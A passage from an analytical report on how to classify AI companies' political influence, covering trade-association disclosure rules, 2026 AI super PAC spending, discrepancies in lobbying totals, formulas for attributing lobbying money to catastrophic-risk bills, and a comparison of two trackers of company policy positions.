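Federal disclosure rules distinguish members that help direct an association's lobbying from members that only pay for it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a member participates actively if it helps choose lobbyists, prioritize bills or plan strategy, or if it serves on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions. A member has a "passive role" if it only pays dues, receives reports on legislation, attends a general meeting, or gives an opinion on equal terms with all the other members, for example in a questionnaire.

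An association has to name a member as an affiliated organisation only if the member contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and participates actively. Since $5,000 is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, whether one is listed depends mainly on its participation. A filing that lists Google as an affiliate is good evidence that Google helped to plan the lobbying, but the coder can infer little from Google's absence, because it might still pay the largest dues of any member.

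The rule determines who is listed on a form, and critics can fairly call it too lenient as a test of responsibility, because an association that depends on dues has reason to avoid annoying the members who pay the most, even if they don't sit on its committees.

Some of a company's work with an association also counts as its own lobbying, because the guidance treats coordination with other people's lobbying as a lobbying activity. If a Google lobbyist spent an afternoon planning with TechNet how to approach senators together, Google would include the cost in its own total.

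### LobbyMap's Relationship Score

LobbyMap treats a company's responsibility for an association as a matter of degree. InfluenceMap scores each association from 0 to 100 with the method it uses for companies. Its staff then rate the strength of the company's tie to the association from 1 to 10. They rate the tie as stronger if the association has fewer than ten members than if it has 200, and stronger still if the company has a board seat or its chief executive chairs the group. They rate it as weaker if the company has openly and clearly disagreed with the association's position on climate change.

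InfluenceMap also rates each association's power from 0 to 10, based on the size of the group and of the companies it represents, and on the opinions of businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups who know the jurisdiction. A company's Relationship Score combines its associations' scores, with more weight for associations that are more powerful or have stronger ties to the company.

Suppose a developer scores 80 on its own lobbying and belongs to three associations. The numbers below are invented, and the weight is the tie multiplied by the influence rating.

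| Association | Its own score | Tie | Influence | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technology group, developer on the board | 30 | 8 | 9 | 72 | 2,160 |
| State business group, dues only | 50 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 900 |
| Small standards group | 80 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 800 |
| Total | | | | 100 | 3,860 |

Dividing 3,860 by 100 gives a Relationship Score of about 39, well inside the range that LobbyMap treats as opposition. A plain average of the three associations would be 53. The weighted score is lower because the developer has its strongest tie to the most powerful and most hostile group.

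If the developer publicly disowned the national group's position and this lowered its tie from 8 to 4, its score would rise to about 43. If it resigned from the group, its score would be about 61.

The four points for dissent seem justified if the developer names the association and the bill while legislators can still act on the information, which is no longer possible by the next year's annual report. The developer still pays dues that the association spends against the measure, but the association's influence depends partly on its claim to speak for its members, and a member that contradicts it in public weakens that claim.

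InfluenceMap combines the company's own score and its Relationship Score into one letter grade. A coder of AI bills should keep them apart, because a combined grade would put the invented developer somewhere in the middle. Readers would assume it was lukewarm, when it supports regulation under its own name and pays for strong opposition under another name.

Coding bill by bill also makes an average unnecessary. Each association can have its own row on the coding sheet, and the company's row then needs one extra field, such as "through CCIA: −2, member, role unknown". A company that only pays dues keeps its own mark, with the association's mark next to it. If the company helped plan the association's campaign and has no recorded position of its own, the coder can give it the association's mark, labeled "through association".

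### The two camps in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs raise the same problem with larger sums. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That is consistent with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which counts $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI committees together, $170 million of it from crypto, leaving $80 million for AI.

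Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. When the group started in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians from both parties in state and national races and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

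Published figures for Leading the Future's income differ widely. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cites federal filings for a total of $125 million. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to Leading the Future, earlier put the total at $75 million, a third of it from the Brockmans. The smaller figure better fits the other evidence. According to Stan, Leading the Future had spent about $52 million shortly before the election and finished with just over $20 million. The $125 million probably includes pledges, some of which were never paid. The Brockmans promised $50 million, but Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relays a New York Times report that Brockman will not complete the gift.

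Meta ran its own committees with company money. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California group, then took back $25 million in July and August, leaving $40 million, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The committees backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a halt to data centre construction. The California group spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. The $79 million total excludes this spending because it covers only seats in Congress.

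Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, does not have to name its donors. It had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July. Koltai found that Public First Action passed $24.3 million to three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

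None of the $40 million in Anthropic's two gifts counts as election spending. Anthropic (2026) says that under the terms of both gifts, the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A Bloomberg Government headline in February described the first gift as a pledge to candidates who favour AI safety, so a coder who relied on the headline would have wrongly counted $20 million as election spending.

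How much the restriction matters is debatable. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that it severely limits what the money can do against Leading the Future. But if Anthropic's money pays for public education, other donors' gifts can go to super PACs. Nonprofits of this kind also can't spend most of their money on campaigns, so spending more on education lets them spend more on elections. However, the other donors had given at least $60 million by June, more than twice what reached the three super PACs, so Public First Action could probably have paid for its campaign spending without Anthropic. The fairest entry is $40 million for advocacy in favour of safeguards, with the restriction in a note.

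### The race Alex Bores lost

The two camps spent most heavily on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. That is about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries, by Sledge's count.

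This race is one of the easiest to code because Bores had written a catastrophic-risk measure. Money spent against him counts as opposition to such measures, and money spent for him counts as support. Given the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of the $15 million goes in its row.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without putting an opponent of safety rules in the seat. It may still have achieved something, because other legislators now know that sponsoring a safety bill can draw a campaign against them, though they also know that someone may spend nearly twice as much to defend them. As with requests to legislators, the election result shouldn't change the code, so it goes in a separate column.

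The general election is a worse guide to results, because a national swing to the Democrats obscured much else. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

### Why election money is harder to code

A super PAC's stated aims usually make its general direction clear, but it is hard for a coder to connect its spending with any particular measure. This is because a super PAC supports a candidate who will vote on hundreds of things, whereas a lobbyist asks for something specific, such as a change to an audit clause.

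A coder should ignore the super PACs' adverts, because they contain whatever the makers think will win votes in the district. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the adverts often did not mention AI. Think Big, the arm of Leading the Future that targets Democratic voters, praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". American Mission, its Republican arm, called Chris Gober in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs that Public First Action funds did the same, supporting a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

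The purpose of spending on safe seats is also unclear. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. White describes a similar practice among crypto committees, which give fairly small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their win rate. Such money can't change who sits in Congress. It probably buys goodwill, as much lobbying does, but it isn't tied to a bill or request that anyone could code as support or opposition.

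A committee's general aims can be less clear than its opponents suggest. According to Gizmodo, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future wrote in a post that outside audits of frontier models "will be important, if implemented properly", but warned that they could become politicised or ineffective. The post names no bill, so it is classified as "general remark, no measure". It is weak evidence compared with the $8.1 million spent against an author of the RAISE Act.

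A workable rule is to code spending as support or opposition only if the candidate had a record on a named catastrophic-risk measure before the money arrived, such as sponsoring a bill, voting on one or publishing a position. For other candidates, the coder records the committee's stated aim and "candidate's position unknown". This leaves much of the $79 million without a direction, which accurately reflects the available evidence.

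### Adding election money to lobbying totals

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes a good case for treating lobbying and election spending as one effort. Election spending affects who takes office and what they dare to support, and lobbyists then try to persuade the winners. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, which lobbying reports don't record. If a classification left out election spending, a company could also appear less opposed by moving its opposition from lobbyists to a super PAC.

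Lobbying and super PAC sums don't belong in one total, though. A lobbying total is one company's spending in one quarter, whereas super PAC money comes largely from individuals, covers a two-year cycle and may remain unspent. The Campaign Legal Center's headline figure of more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors includes gifts to both camps, so it is a reasonable measure of how hard the industry is trying to influence politics, but not of in which direction.

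Adding up committees' filings can also count the same dollar twice. Leading the Future sent $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which then spent the money on adverts. Summing all three committees' spending would count up to $40 million twice. Public First PAC likewise passed $4 million to Jobs and Democracy. A coder should count money only when a committee spends it for or against a candidate.

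The best approach is to list election money next to the lobbying total, under the same company if that company gave it, and never add the two. For scale, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying spending in 2025 at a record $130 million.

### When the donor is an executive

The hardest question is whether the Brockmans' $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future (LTF) should count as OpenAI's. OpenAI says that Brockman and his wife gave it in a personal capacity. The company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* on June 1, 2026, and Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes its assurance that "OpenAI does not direct the activities of LTF". The Tech Oversight Project calls that assurance a lie, arguing that OpenAI's president both founded and funded the super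 PAC.

Brockman's gift can reasonably be counted as OpenAI's or as his own. An executive's politics are not automatically the company's, and many OpenAI staff disliked the gift. Transformer reported that they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about it in May, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees with Brockman's later retreat. But legislators are unlikely to forget that he works at OpenAI, and his fortune depends on the rules his money helps to shape. His record is also mixed. Koltai cites an October Reuters report that he had urged AI safeguards while the group he funded opposed regulation.

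The same rule should apply to every company. If the donor is a founder, chief executive, president or director, the coder lists the gift on the company's page with the donor's name and the label "personal", as the table of state bills does for Elon Musk's support of SB 1047. A spouse's share of a joint gift goes in the same entry. The gift counts as the company's only if there is evidence that the company paid, asked for the gift or had its staff help run the recipient. The coder leaves out gifts from more junior employees. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz get their own rows because they own parts of many AI companies. Only money the recipient received counts, so Brockman's cancelled $25 million goes in a note.

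Under this rule, OpenAI's page would list $25 million to Leading the Future as personal, and Anthropic's would do the same for the $1 million that Dario Amodei gave to Public First's super PAC network, according to Sledge. Neither amount would count toward the company's total. Critics will say that this lets a company avoid responsibility for a donation by having its president make it. But the page would still show the donation, and readers who think executives' money is company money could add it to both companies' totals.

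## Dividing the money between sides

With election money in its own column, the coder still has to deal with the single figure each company enters on its quarterly report. For April to June 2026, Anthropic entered $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These add up to $4.42 million, but POGO's figure of about $7.5 million for the next quarter, a 23 percent rise, implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. A rise from $4.42 million would have been about 70 percent.

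### Why the totals disagree

The same thing happens in the third quarter of 2025. POGO put lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 at 61 percent above that quarter, which implies about $4.7 million for the 2025 quarter. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) lists $1.9 million for Nvidia, $920,000 for OpenAI and about $1 million for Anthropic in the 2025 quarter, a total of about $3.8 million.

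| Quarter | Companies' own reports | Implied by POGO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $3.8 million | $4.7 million | $0.8 million |
| April to June 2026 | $4.4 million | $6.1 million | $1.7 million |

The most likely explanation is that POGO added the reports of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own. When a company with its own lobbyists also hires a firm, both of them file. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the company is supposed to include everything it pays outside firms in its total, so that total should be larger than the firms' fees. Adding up every filing with Anthropic as the client therefore counts the fees twice.

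The known fees fit this explanation. An article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, a Washington lobbying firm, puts outside fees for the first quarter of 2026 at $490,000 for Anthropic and $330,000 for OpenAI. Together, these fees would cover about half of the second-quarter gap. Nvidia also uses several firms. The Nickles Group reported $320,000 from Nvidia over four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *NVIDIA Corporation*, and BGR Government Affairs files for Nvidia in the U.S. Senate database. The gap doubled between the two quarters in the table, and Anthropic took on six more firms in that time.

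Some of the gap may have another cause. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit arm has filed separately from its business, but Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reports that the nonprofit spent $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, which is too little to explain much of the gap. If repeated fees account for the whole gap, the three companies spent between $5.4 million and $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, not $7.5 million.

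The Washington Examiner seems to have made the same mistake. It lists Anthropic's lobbying spending as $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, a total of $2.28 million. Anthropic's own reports show about $3.1 million for the whole year and $1.27 million for the first half, which leaves about $1.83 million for the second half.

Totals should use the company's own report wherever there is one and ignore the outside firms' reports. In quarters when a company has no lobbyists of its own, the firms' reports are the only record and should count. For example, the Washington Examiner includes $210,000 that Anthropic spent in 2023, before it had its own lobbyists, and leaving that money out would understate the total.

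### Other ways to get a total wrong

Trade associations cause a smaller version of the problem. A company has to ask each association what part of its dues went on lobbying and include that part in its own total. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up companies and associations together, so it counts some dues twice. The two associations it names, TechNet and NetChoice, spent $500,000 in the second quarter, so the overlap can't be more than about 2 percent of the sum. (A subheading on the same page assigns the half-year total of $41.8 million to April through June, which would double the rate of spending for anyone who read no further.)

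Deciding how to count parent companies is a bigger problem. Issue One puts Alphabet's lobbying spending at $5.3 million for the quarter, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million. Alphabet owns other businesses that may file their own reports, so a coder should decide which of them count and apply the same rule to Meta and Microsoft.

Amended reports can also inflate totals. Quiver Quantitative, a site that posts new filings, listed $1.44 million for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025 and, in a separate post with the same issue list, $1.46 million. The second looks like a correction, so adding the two would count Nvidia's spending for the quarter twice.

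Checking any published total against its parts also helps. Quartz (2026) says Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia spent a combined $21.25 million in the second quarter. The companies' separate figures add up to only $17.86 million. The Next Web's wording suggests the larger number also covers Apple and Tesla.

Even correct totals are not quite comparable, because companies can use different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia's first-quarter report used Method C, which follows the tax code's definition, and filers must keep one method for the whole calendar year. Method C totals must include spending on state and local lobbying and on urging the public to write to Congress, which Anthropic's Method A leaves out. But the tax definition also covers contacts with far fewer executive-branch officials, and Nvidia lobbies the administration heavily. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell which effect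 is larger, so The Next Web's finding that Anthropic outspends Nvidia is true of the reported totals but may not be true of actual lobbying spending.

Method A also leaves room for judgement. The House guidance allows a company to estimate its spending from the share of time each employee gives to lobbying, or to report the whole budget of its Washington office, including the cost of support staff such as receptionists.

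### Rules for splitting one total

A coder who trusts the $1.97 million figure still needs an attribution rule, which is a stated method for deciding what part of that money paid for lobbying on catastrophic-risk measures.

The simplest rule counts all of a company's lobbying money on one side. Anthropic supports safety rules, so its $1.97 million counts as support. This is crude but has some merit, because lobbyists sell access and trust. A senator's aide who has had useful help from a company on health care will take its call about audits. On this view, a company's whole Washington office works toward all of the company's goals. But those goals go beyond safety rules, and an office that helps pass an audit bill also helps win Pentagon contracts.

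Another rule splits the total equally across the issues on the report, as Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* does. A coder can also weight each issue by how often it appears or by how many lobbyists the company names on each page.

Anthropic's second-quarter report has enough detail to try all of these. Many of its 25 entries appear on several pages, including the three that may concern catastrophic risk and the six on export controls, so the seven pages contain 76 entries, counting repeats. The computer, science and defence pages each list seven lobbyists, the labour page five, the health and energy pages three each, and the consumer safety page two.

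| Rule | Three safety entries | Six export-control entries | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole total to one side | $1,970,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares for the 25 entries | $236,000 | $473,000 | $1,261,000 |
| Equal shares for the 76 appearances | $233,000 | $467,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Equal shares for the 7 pages, then for the entries on each page | $114,000 | $229,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Pages weighted by lobbyists named, then equal shares | $165,000 | $330,000 | $1,475,000 |

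The rules for dividing the money give amounts for catastrophic-risk measures that differ by a factor of two, and none is obviously best. Under all of them, the amount depends on how the filer words and groups the entries. Anthropic lists "Artificial Intelligence Distillation" and "Export Controls and Distillation" as separate entries. Merging them would have raised every other entry's share. A company that wanted to look less active on safety could add ten minor bills to the list. In late 2025, OpenAI listed four subjects on a single line of its computer-industry page, so a coder must either assign a quarter of the page's money to "Artificial intelligence" or assign none to safety.

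The number of lobbyists listed for an area doesn't show how much work they did there, because the form records only that each was active in it. Anthony Cimino is listed on all seven pages, and he would count once for health care and once for export controls even if he spent a morning on the first and two months on the second. The company's report also leaves out outside lobbyists.

A published total can also depend on one of these rules. Bloomberg Government, which put AI lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025, wrote that the recording industry's association paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, "rivaling big tech juggernauts such as NVIDIA". Nvidia reported $4.9 million for 2025. Bloomberg Government also ranked a songwriters' society above Apple, which spent $2.7 million in the last quarter alone, by Axios' count. It must have counted only part of what these companies spent, presumably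 the part it assigned to AI, so the $130 million can't be compared with company totals.

### Net spending and its limits

All of these rules are special cases of one formula. A company's net spending on catastrophic-risk measures is

N = E × (w₁r₁d₁ + w₂r₂d₂ + …),

or E × Σ wₖrₖdₖ for short. E is the company's total for the quarter. For each issue k, wₖ is the share of the total that went on it, rₖ is its relevance to catastrophic risk, from 0 to 1, and dₖ is the direction, from −1 for full opposition to +1 for full support. The shares are never negative and they add up to 1. A coder who uses the −2 to +2 marks can get d by multiplying the mark by the measure's effect on current law (+1 or −1) and halving the result.

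This example divides Anthropic's $1.97 million equally among its 25 entries. If the three safety entries are fully relevant, the rest are irrelevant, and the direction is +1, then N is 3/25 of the total, or about +$236,000.

The form supplies E. A coder can argue for values of r and d from letters and bills. But nobody outside the company knows w, so the useful question is how far N can move as the shares change. Call the smallest of the products rₖdₖ m, and the largest M. Each product is at least m, so the weighted sum is at least m × (w₁ + w₂ + …), which is just m, because the shares add up to 1. By the same steps it is at most M. So

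E × m ≤ N ≤ E × M.

These limits cannot be tightened without more information. If a company had spent everything on the issue with the largest product, N would equal E × M exactly, and nothing on the form rules that out.

Nearly every company lobbies on something irrelevant to catastrophe, such as procurement, for which r is 0, so the range nearly always includes zero. The coder knows which side of zero N is on if all the company's relevant positions point the same way, but not if it supports one measure and opposes another.

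The formula also shows the problem with counting the whole total as either support or opposition. For a company that supports every relevant measure, this treats the top of the range, E × M, as the estimate.

Outside firms' reports distort the totals, but they are useful here because each one gives a fee and a list of issues. If a firm reports $100,000 from Anthropic and lists a single audit bill, then at least 5 percent of Anthropic's lobbying spending that quarter went to that bill, which narrows the range a little. Most firms list several subjects, so this method is of limited use, but it provides evidence about w that doesn't depend on how the company words its own form.

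### The second quarter worked through

Axios and The Next Web report that Meta spent $5.99 million in the same quarter, which is consistent with Issue One's figure of nearly $6 million. Meta's spending was 58 percent of the four companies' $10.41 million total.

The directions below are deliberately simple: each is either +1 for support or −1 for opposition. Anthropic counts as a supporter of safety rules when the baseline is current federal law, and as an opponent when it is the FRONTIER Act. Both classifications are based on the October draft, which came after the quarter, but the company described it as its June framework put into legal language. OpenAI counts as a supporter because it backed the June executive order on voluntary testing. Meta counts as an opponent because of a press report that its lobbyists wanted a ban on state AI laws in 2025, though this evidence is old and thin.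 On the chip bills, Anthropic counts as a supporter and Nvidia as an opponent, and the bills get full relevance if the coder includes them.

| Assumptions | Supporting | Opposing | Ratio | Net spending lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal law, chip bills included | $3.17m | $7.24m | 1 to 2.3 | −$7.24m and +$3.17m |
| Anthropic judged against the FRONTIER Act, chip bills included | $1.20m | $9.21m | 1 to 7.7 | −$9.21m and +$3.17m |
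| Current federal law, chip bills dropped | $3.17m | $5.99m | 1 to 1.9 | −$5.99m and +$3.17m |
| Anthropic judged against the FRONTIER Act, chip bills dropped | $1.20m | $7.96m | 1 to 6.6 | −$7.96m and +$1.20m |

The columns for the two sides use the crude rule, which counts each company's whole total as support or opposition based on its position on safety rules, or on chips for Nvidia. The last column uses the formula. In the second row, Anthropic opposes on safety and supports on chips, so its own net amount could be anywhere from −$1.97 million to +$1.97 million.

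Changing Anthropic's baseline more than triples the ratio. Dropping the chip bills matters less because it removes only Nvidia's $1.25 million. Depending on the coding choices, the same four forms can put all the money assigned a direction on either side. If a coder also judges OpenAI's backing for the executive order against a binding review, OpenAI's money moves to the opposing side too. With the chip bills included, that side then has all $10.41 million, which matches Brendan Steinhauser's phrase "all of the money", at least for these four companies. If the coder instead keeps current law as the baseline, drops the chip bills, and records Meta as "direction unknown", which its 2026 filings would justify, all the money assigned a direction is on the supporting side.

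The crude rule has little to do with catastrophic risk, as Meta's lobbying shows. According to Axios, Meta's lobbyists focused on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other subjects. At most one of those four could concern catastrophic risk. Meta's spending is the largest item on the opposing side of the table, but most of it probably went to lobbying on online child safety.

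If the coder could show that no company spent more than a quarter of its total on the relevant measures, the range in the top row would shrink to between −$1.81 million and +$0.79 million. The ratio between the two sides would stay the same if every company spent the same fraction, but the fractions surely differ. If Anthropic spent half of its money on safety measures and Meta spent a twentieth, Anthropic would have spent about $1 million and Meta about $300,000, although Meta's total is three times as large.

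A ratio between the sides is therefore worth publishing only with its assumptions, and I would rather see the last column than the ratio.

### How economists have signed lobbying money

Economists faced this problem long before AI companies began lobbying. Some work out which firms would gain or lose from a bill and assume that each lobbies accordingly, without looking at the positions firms take.

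Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode's *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019) separates companies that stood to gain from the Waxman-Markey bill from those that stood to lose. The bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. People could bet online on whether the country would adopt such a system, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the odds. Meng and Rode looked at how each listed company's share price moved with those odds, taking a rise as the odds increased to mean that the company stood to gain and a fall to mean that it stood to lose. They then compared these stakes with the companies' lobbying reports.

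Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, and those with more to gain or lose spent more. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying by the expected losers was more effective than lobbying by the expected winners. They estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent, and that this drop caused $60 billion in expected climate damage.

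The design is very useful for classifying AI lobbying because it doesn't depend on what companies say. It would work quite well for Nvidia and the chip bills, because the bills' odds have moved sharply this autumn, Nvidia's shares trade every day, and China is a large enough market to affect the share price. The safety bills would be much harder to study this way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in the second quarter, and Anthropic has had them only since November 19. Meta does, but an audit rule for frontier models would hardly move its share price because the company makes its money from advertising.

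A deeper problem is that a company's position can differ from what would profit it. Like the software that inferred positions from a company's neighbours, this method would probably have put Anthropic and OpenAI on the same side of the Massachusetts bill. It identifies who would gain, which belongs in the motive column.

The finding about losers and winners applies here, at least as a warning. Net spending treats a dollar for a bill as cancelling a dollar against it. If opponents' dollars have more effect, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one, then equal spending on opposite sides doesn't balance out, and a net total (N) of zero for the industry would understate the opposition. Nobody has measured the difference for AI bills, so a coder shouldn't invent a weight for it. It is enough to note beside the number that it may understate opposition.

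For *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang collected all the federal energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy sector's lobbying on it. She then estimated a model in which firms with different stakes choose how much to spend to make a policy more or less likely to pass. The spending had a real but very small effect on a policy's chance of passing, yet its average return was over 130 percent.

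Those two results are compatible because the policies were worth so much. For example, export restrictions have cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, about ten thousand times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Although sales aren't profit, lobbying that reduced the odds of such a restriction by a small fraction of one percentage point would pay for itself.

The size of a lobbying budget is weak evidence of how much a company cares, and even weaker evidence of how much its lobbying changed. Even if every company published its shares and N were known to the dollar, N would measure effort rather than influence. Kang studied individual policies rather than whole bills because the same policy can appear in several bills. Likewise, each clause with its own row on the coding sheet should be its own issue k in the formula.

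### Leaving the total whole

The remaining option is not to divide the money at all. InfluenceMap does something close to this in LobbyMap, which gives each company a direction score and a separate Engagement Intensity score, both from 0 to 100. The intensity score doesn't depend on which side the company is on. An intensity score above 12 means active engagement, and one above 25 means highly active or strategic engagement. InfluenceMap publishes no direction score for companies with an intensity score below 5.

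How strongly a company favours a bill is recorded separately from how much it lobbies. If the two numbers were multiplied together, a company that mildly favours a bill and lobbies constantly could have the same net score as one that strongly favours it and rarely mentions it, even though a legislator would notice the difference.

InfluenceMap measures intensity from public evidence rather than dollars, and as of its 2024 methodology it was still only considering whether to use lobbying disclosures as a source. Its measure is therefore specific to climate, which a spending total can't be, but a company that lobbies mostly in private will look inactive. The LD-2 total covers private lobbying too. Because each measure captures something the other misses, a coder should report both.

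The objection to leaving the total whole is that readers will divide it themselves, and badly. A journalist who sees "supports safety rules" next to "$1.97 million" will write that Anthropic spent $1.97 million supporting safety rules. This will happen. The best protection is to put the range in the same line as the total, so that it is harder to quote one without the other. For Anthropic's second quarter, leaving out the chip bills, the line might read:

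Federal lobbying on all subjects totaled $1.97 million, and 3 of the 25 entries may concern catastrophic risk. Because the share spent on each issue is not disclosed, net spending on catastrophic-risk measures can only be given as a range. It is between $0 and +$1.97 million when measured against current federal law, and between −$1.97 million and $0 when measured against the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

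## Checking a published classification

Most people who want to know where a company stands will look up a published table rather than read letters and split spending totals themselves. A good way to judge how much to trust a table is to compare it with another table of the same companies and trace each difference to its cause.

Two trackers covered the large American developers in late 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone and without funding, built AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed what AI companies were doing about extreme risks. His September 2025 review of the companies' policy advocacy covers each of the main bills in a line or two, with plain labels such as "opposes".

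The other is the "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" indicator in the AI Safety Index, a scorecard that the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The institute's staff summarize the public evidence on each company in about a paragraph, and a panel of outside experts gives grades. The edition closest in time to Stein-Perlman's review came out in December 2025. The newest, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July with evidence up to June 3.

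The panel's grades are little use for classifying lobbying, so the staff's paragraphs are the better comparison. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, each company gets one letter for the whole domain, and each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B− in that domain in July, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much of the grade reflects their lobbying and how much reflects their reporting of incidents.

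The table below gives AI Lab Watch's label first and the institute's December 2025 label second. "For" and "against" refer to whatever the row names, and a dash means no entry. The labels condense the trackers' wording and sometimes go beyond it. On Meta and SB 53, for example, Stein-Perlman only quotes the company's praise.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
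| California SB 1047 | neutral / for | against / against | against / against | against / against | for / for |
| California SB 53 | for / for | against / no stance | – / against | for / no stance | – / no stance |
| New York RAISE Act | against / – | – / – | against / against | against / against | – / no stance |
| Federal preemption | against / mixed | for / for | for / for | for / for | – / no stance |
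| Strict duties in the EU AI Act | – / – | against / against | against / against | against / against | – / no stance |

### OpenAI and SB 53

The oddest difference is over OpenAI's position on SB 53, because both trackers rely on the same letter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent it to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025. The institute quotes the letter under its preemption heading but lists OpenAI's position on SB 53 as "No public stance".

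The letter's heading, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), doesn't name a bill. Perhaps the institute's rule is that a company takes a stance on a bill only by naming it. That rule is somewhat reasonable, because OpenAI has named bills in other letters. The subject line of its 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (OpenAI, 2024), ends with "OPPOSE" in capitals, and that of its August 2026 letter on children's chatbots, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (OpenAI, 2026), ends with "SUPPORT". A company that names the bill and its position in those two subject lines but not in a third may be choosing not to take a position.

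But the letter contains a request that bears directly on SB 53. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Lehane asked Newsom to "consider frontier model developers compliant" with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the European code by the time of Stein-Perlman's review. If Newsom had granted the request as worded, those three would have met California's rules without doing anything more, while Meta, which refused to sign, would have had to comply some other way. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) also warned of a patchwork of state rules that "could slow innovation without improving safety".

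The institute has a partial defence, because the letter came before September 5, when legislators narrowed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes included limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. If OpenAI said nothing about the later text, "no public stance" is true of the September version but not the August one. The institute doesn't say which version it means.

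AI Lab Watch comes closer here, though "opposes" is a notch stronger than a request for an exemption supports.

### Three differences over Anthropic

On SB 1047, both trackers use the same letter's statement that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The institute reads this as cautious support, while Stein-Perlman reads it as neutrality and thinks many people have made too much of it.

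The institute and Stein-Perlman apply different rules, so more evidence won't settle their disagreement. The institute counts an assessment of a bill as a position on it, while Stein-Perlman asks whether the assessment amounts to wanting the bill signed. Both rules are fair, but neither the institute nor Stein-Perlman states the rule they use, so a reader who sees only one table can't tell that the label depends on the rule. Stein-Perlman separates the final bill from the earlier text, on which Anthropic registered "support if amended", while the institute combines the two in one entry.

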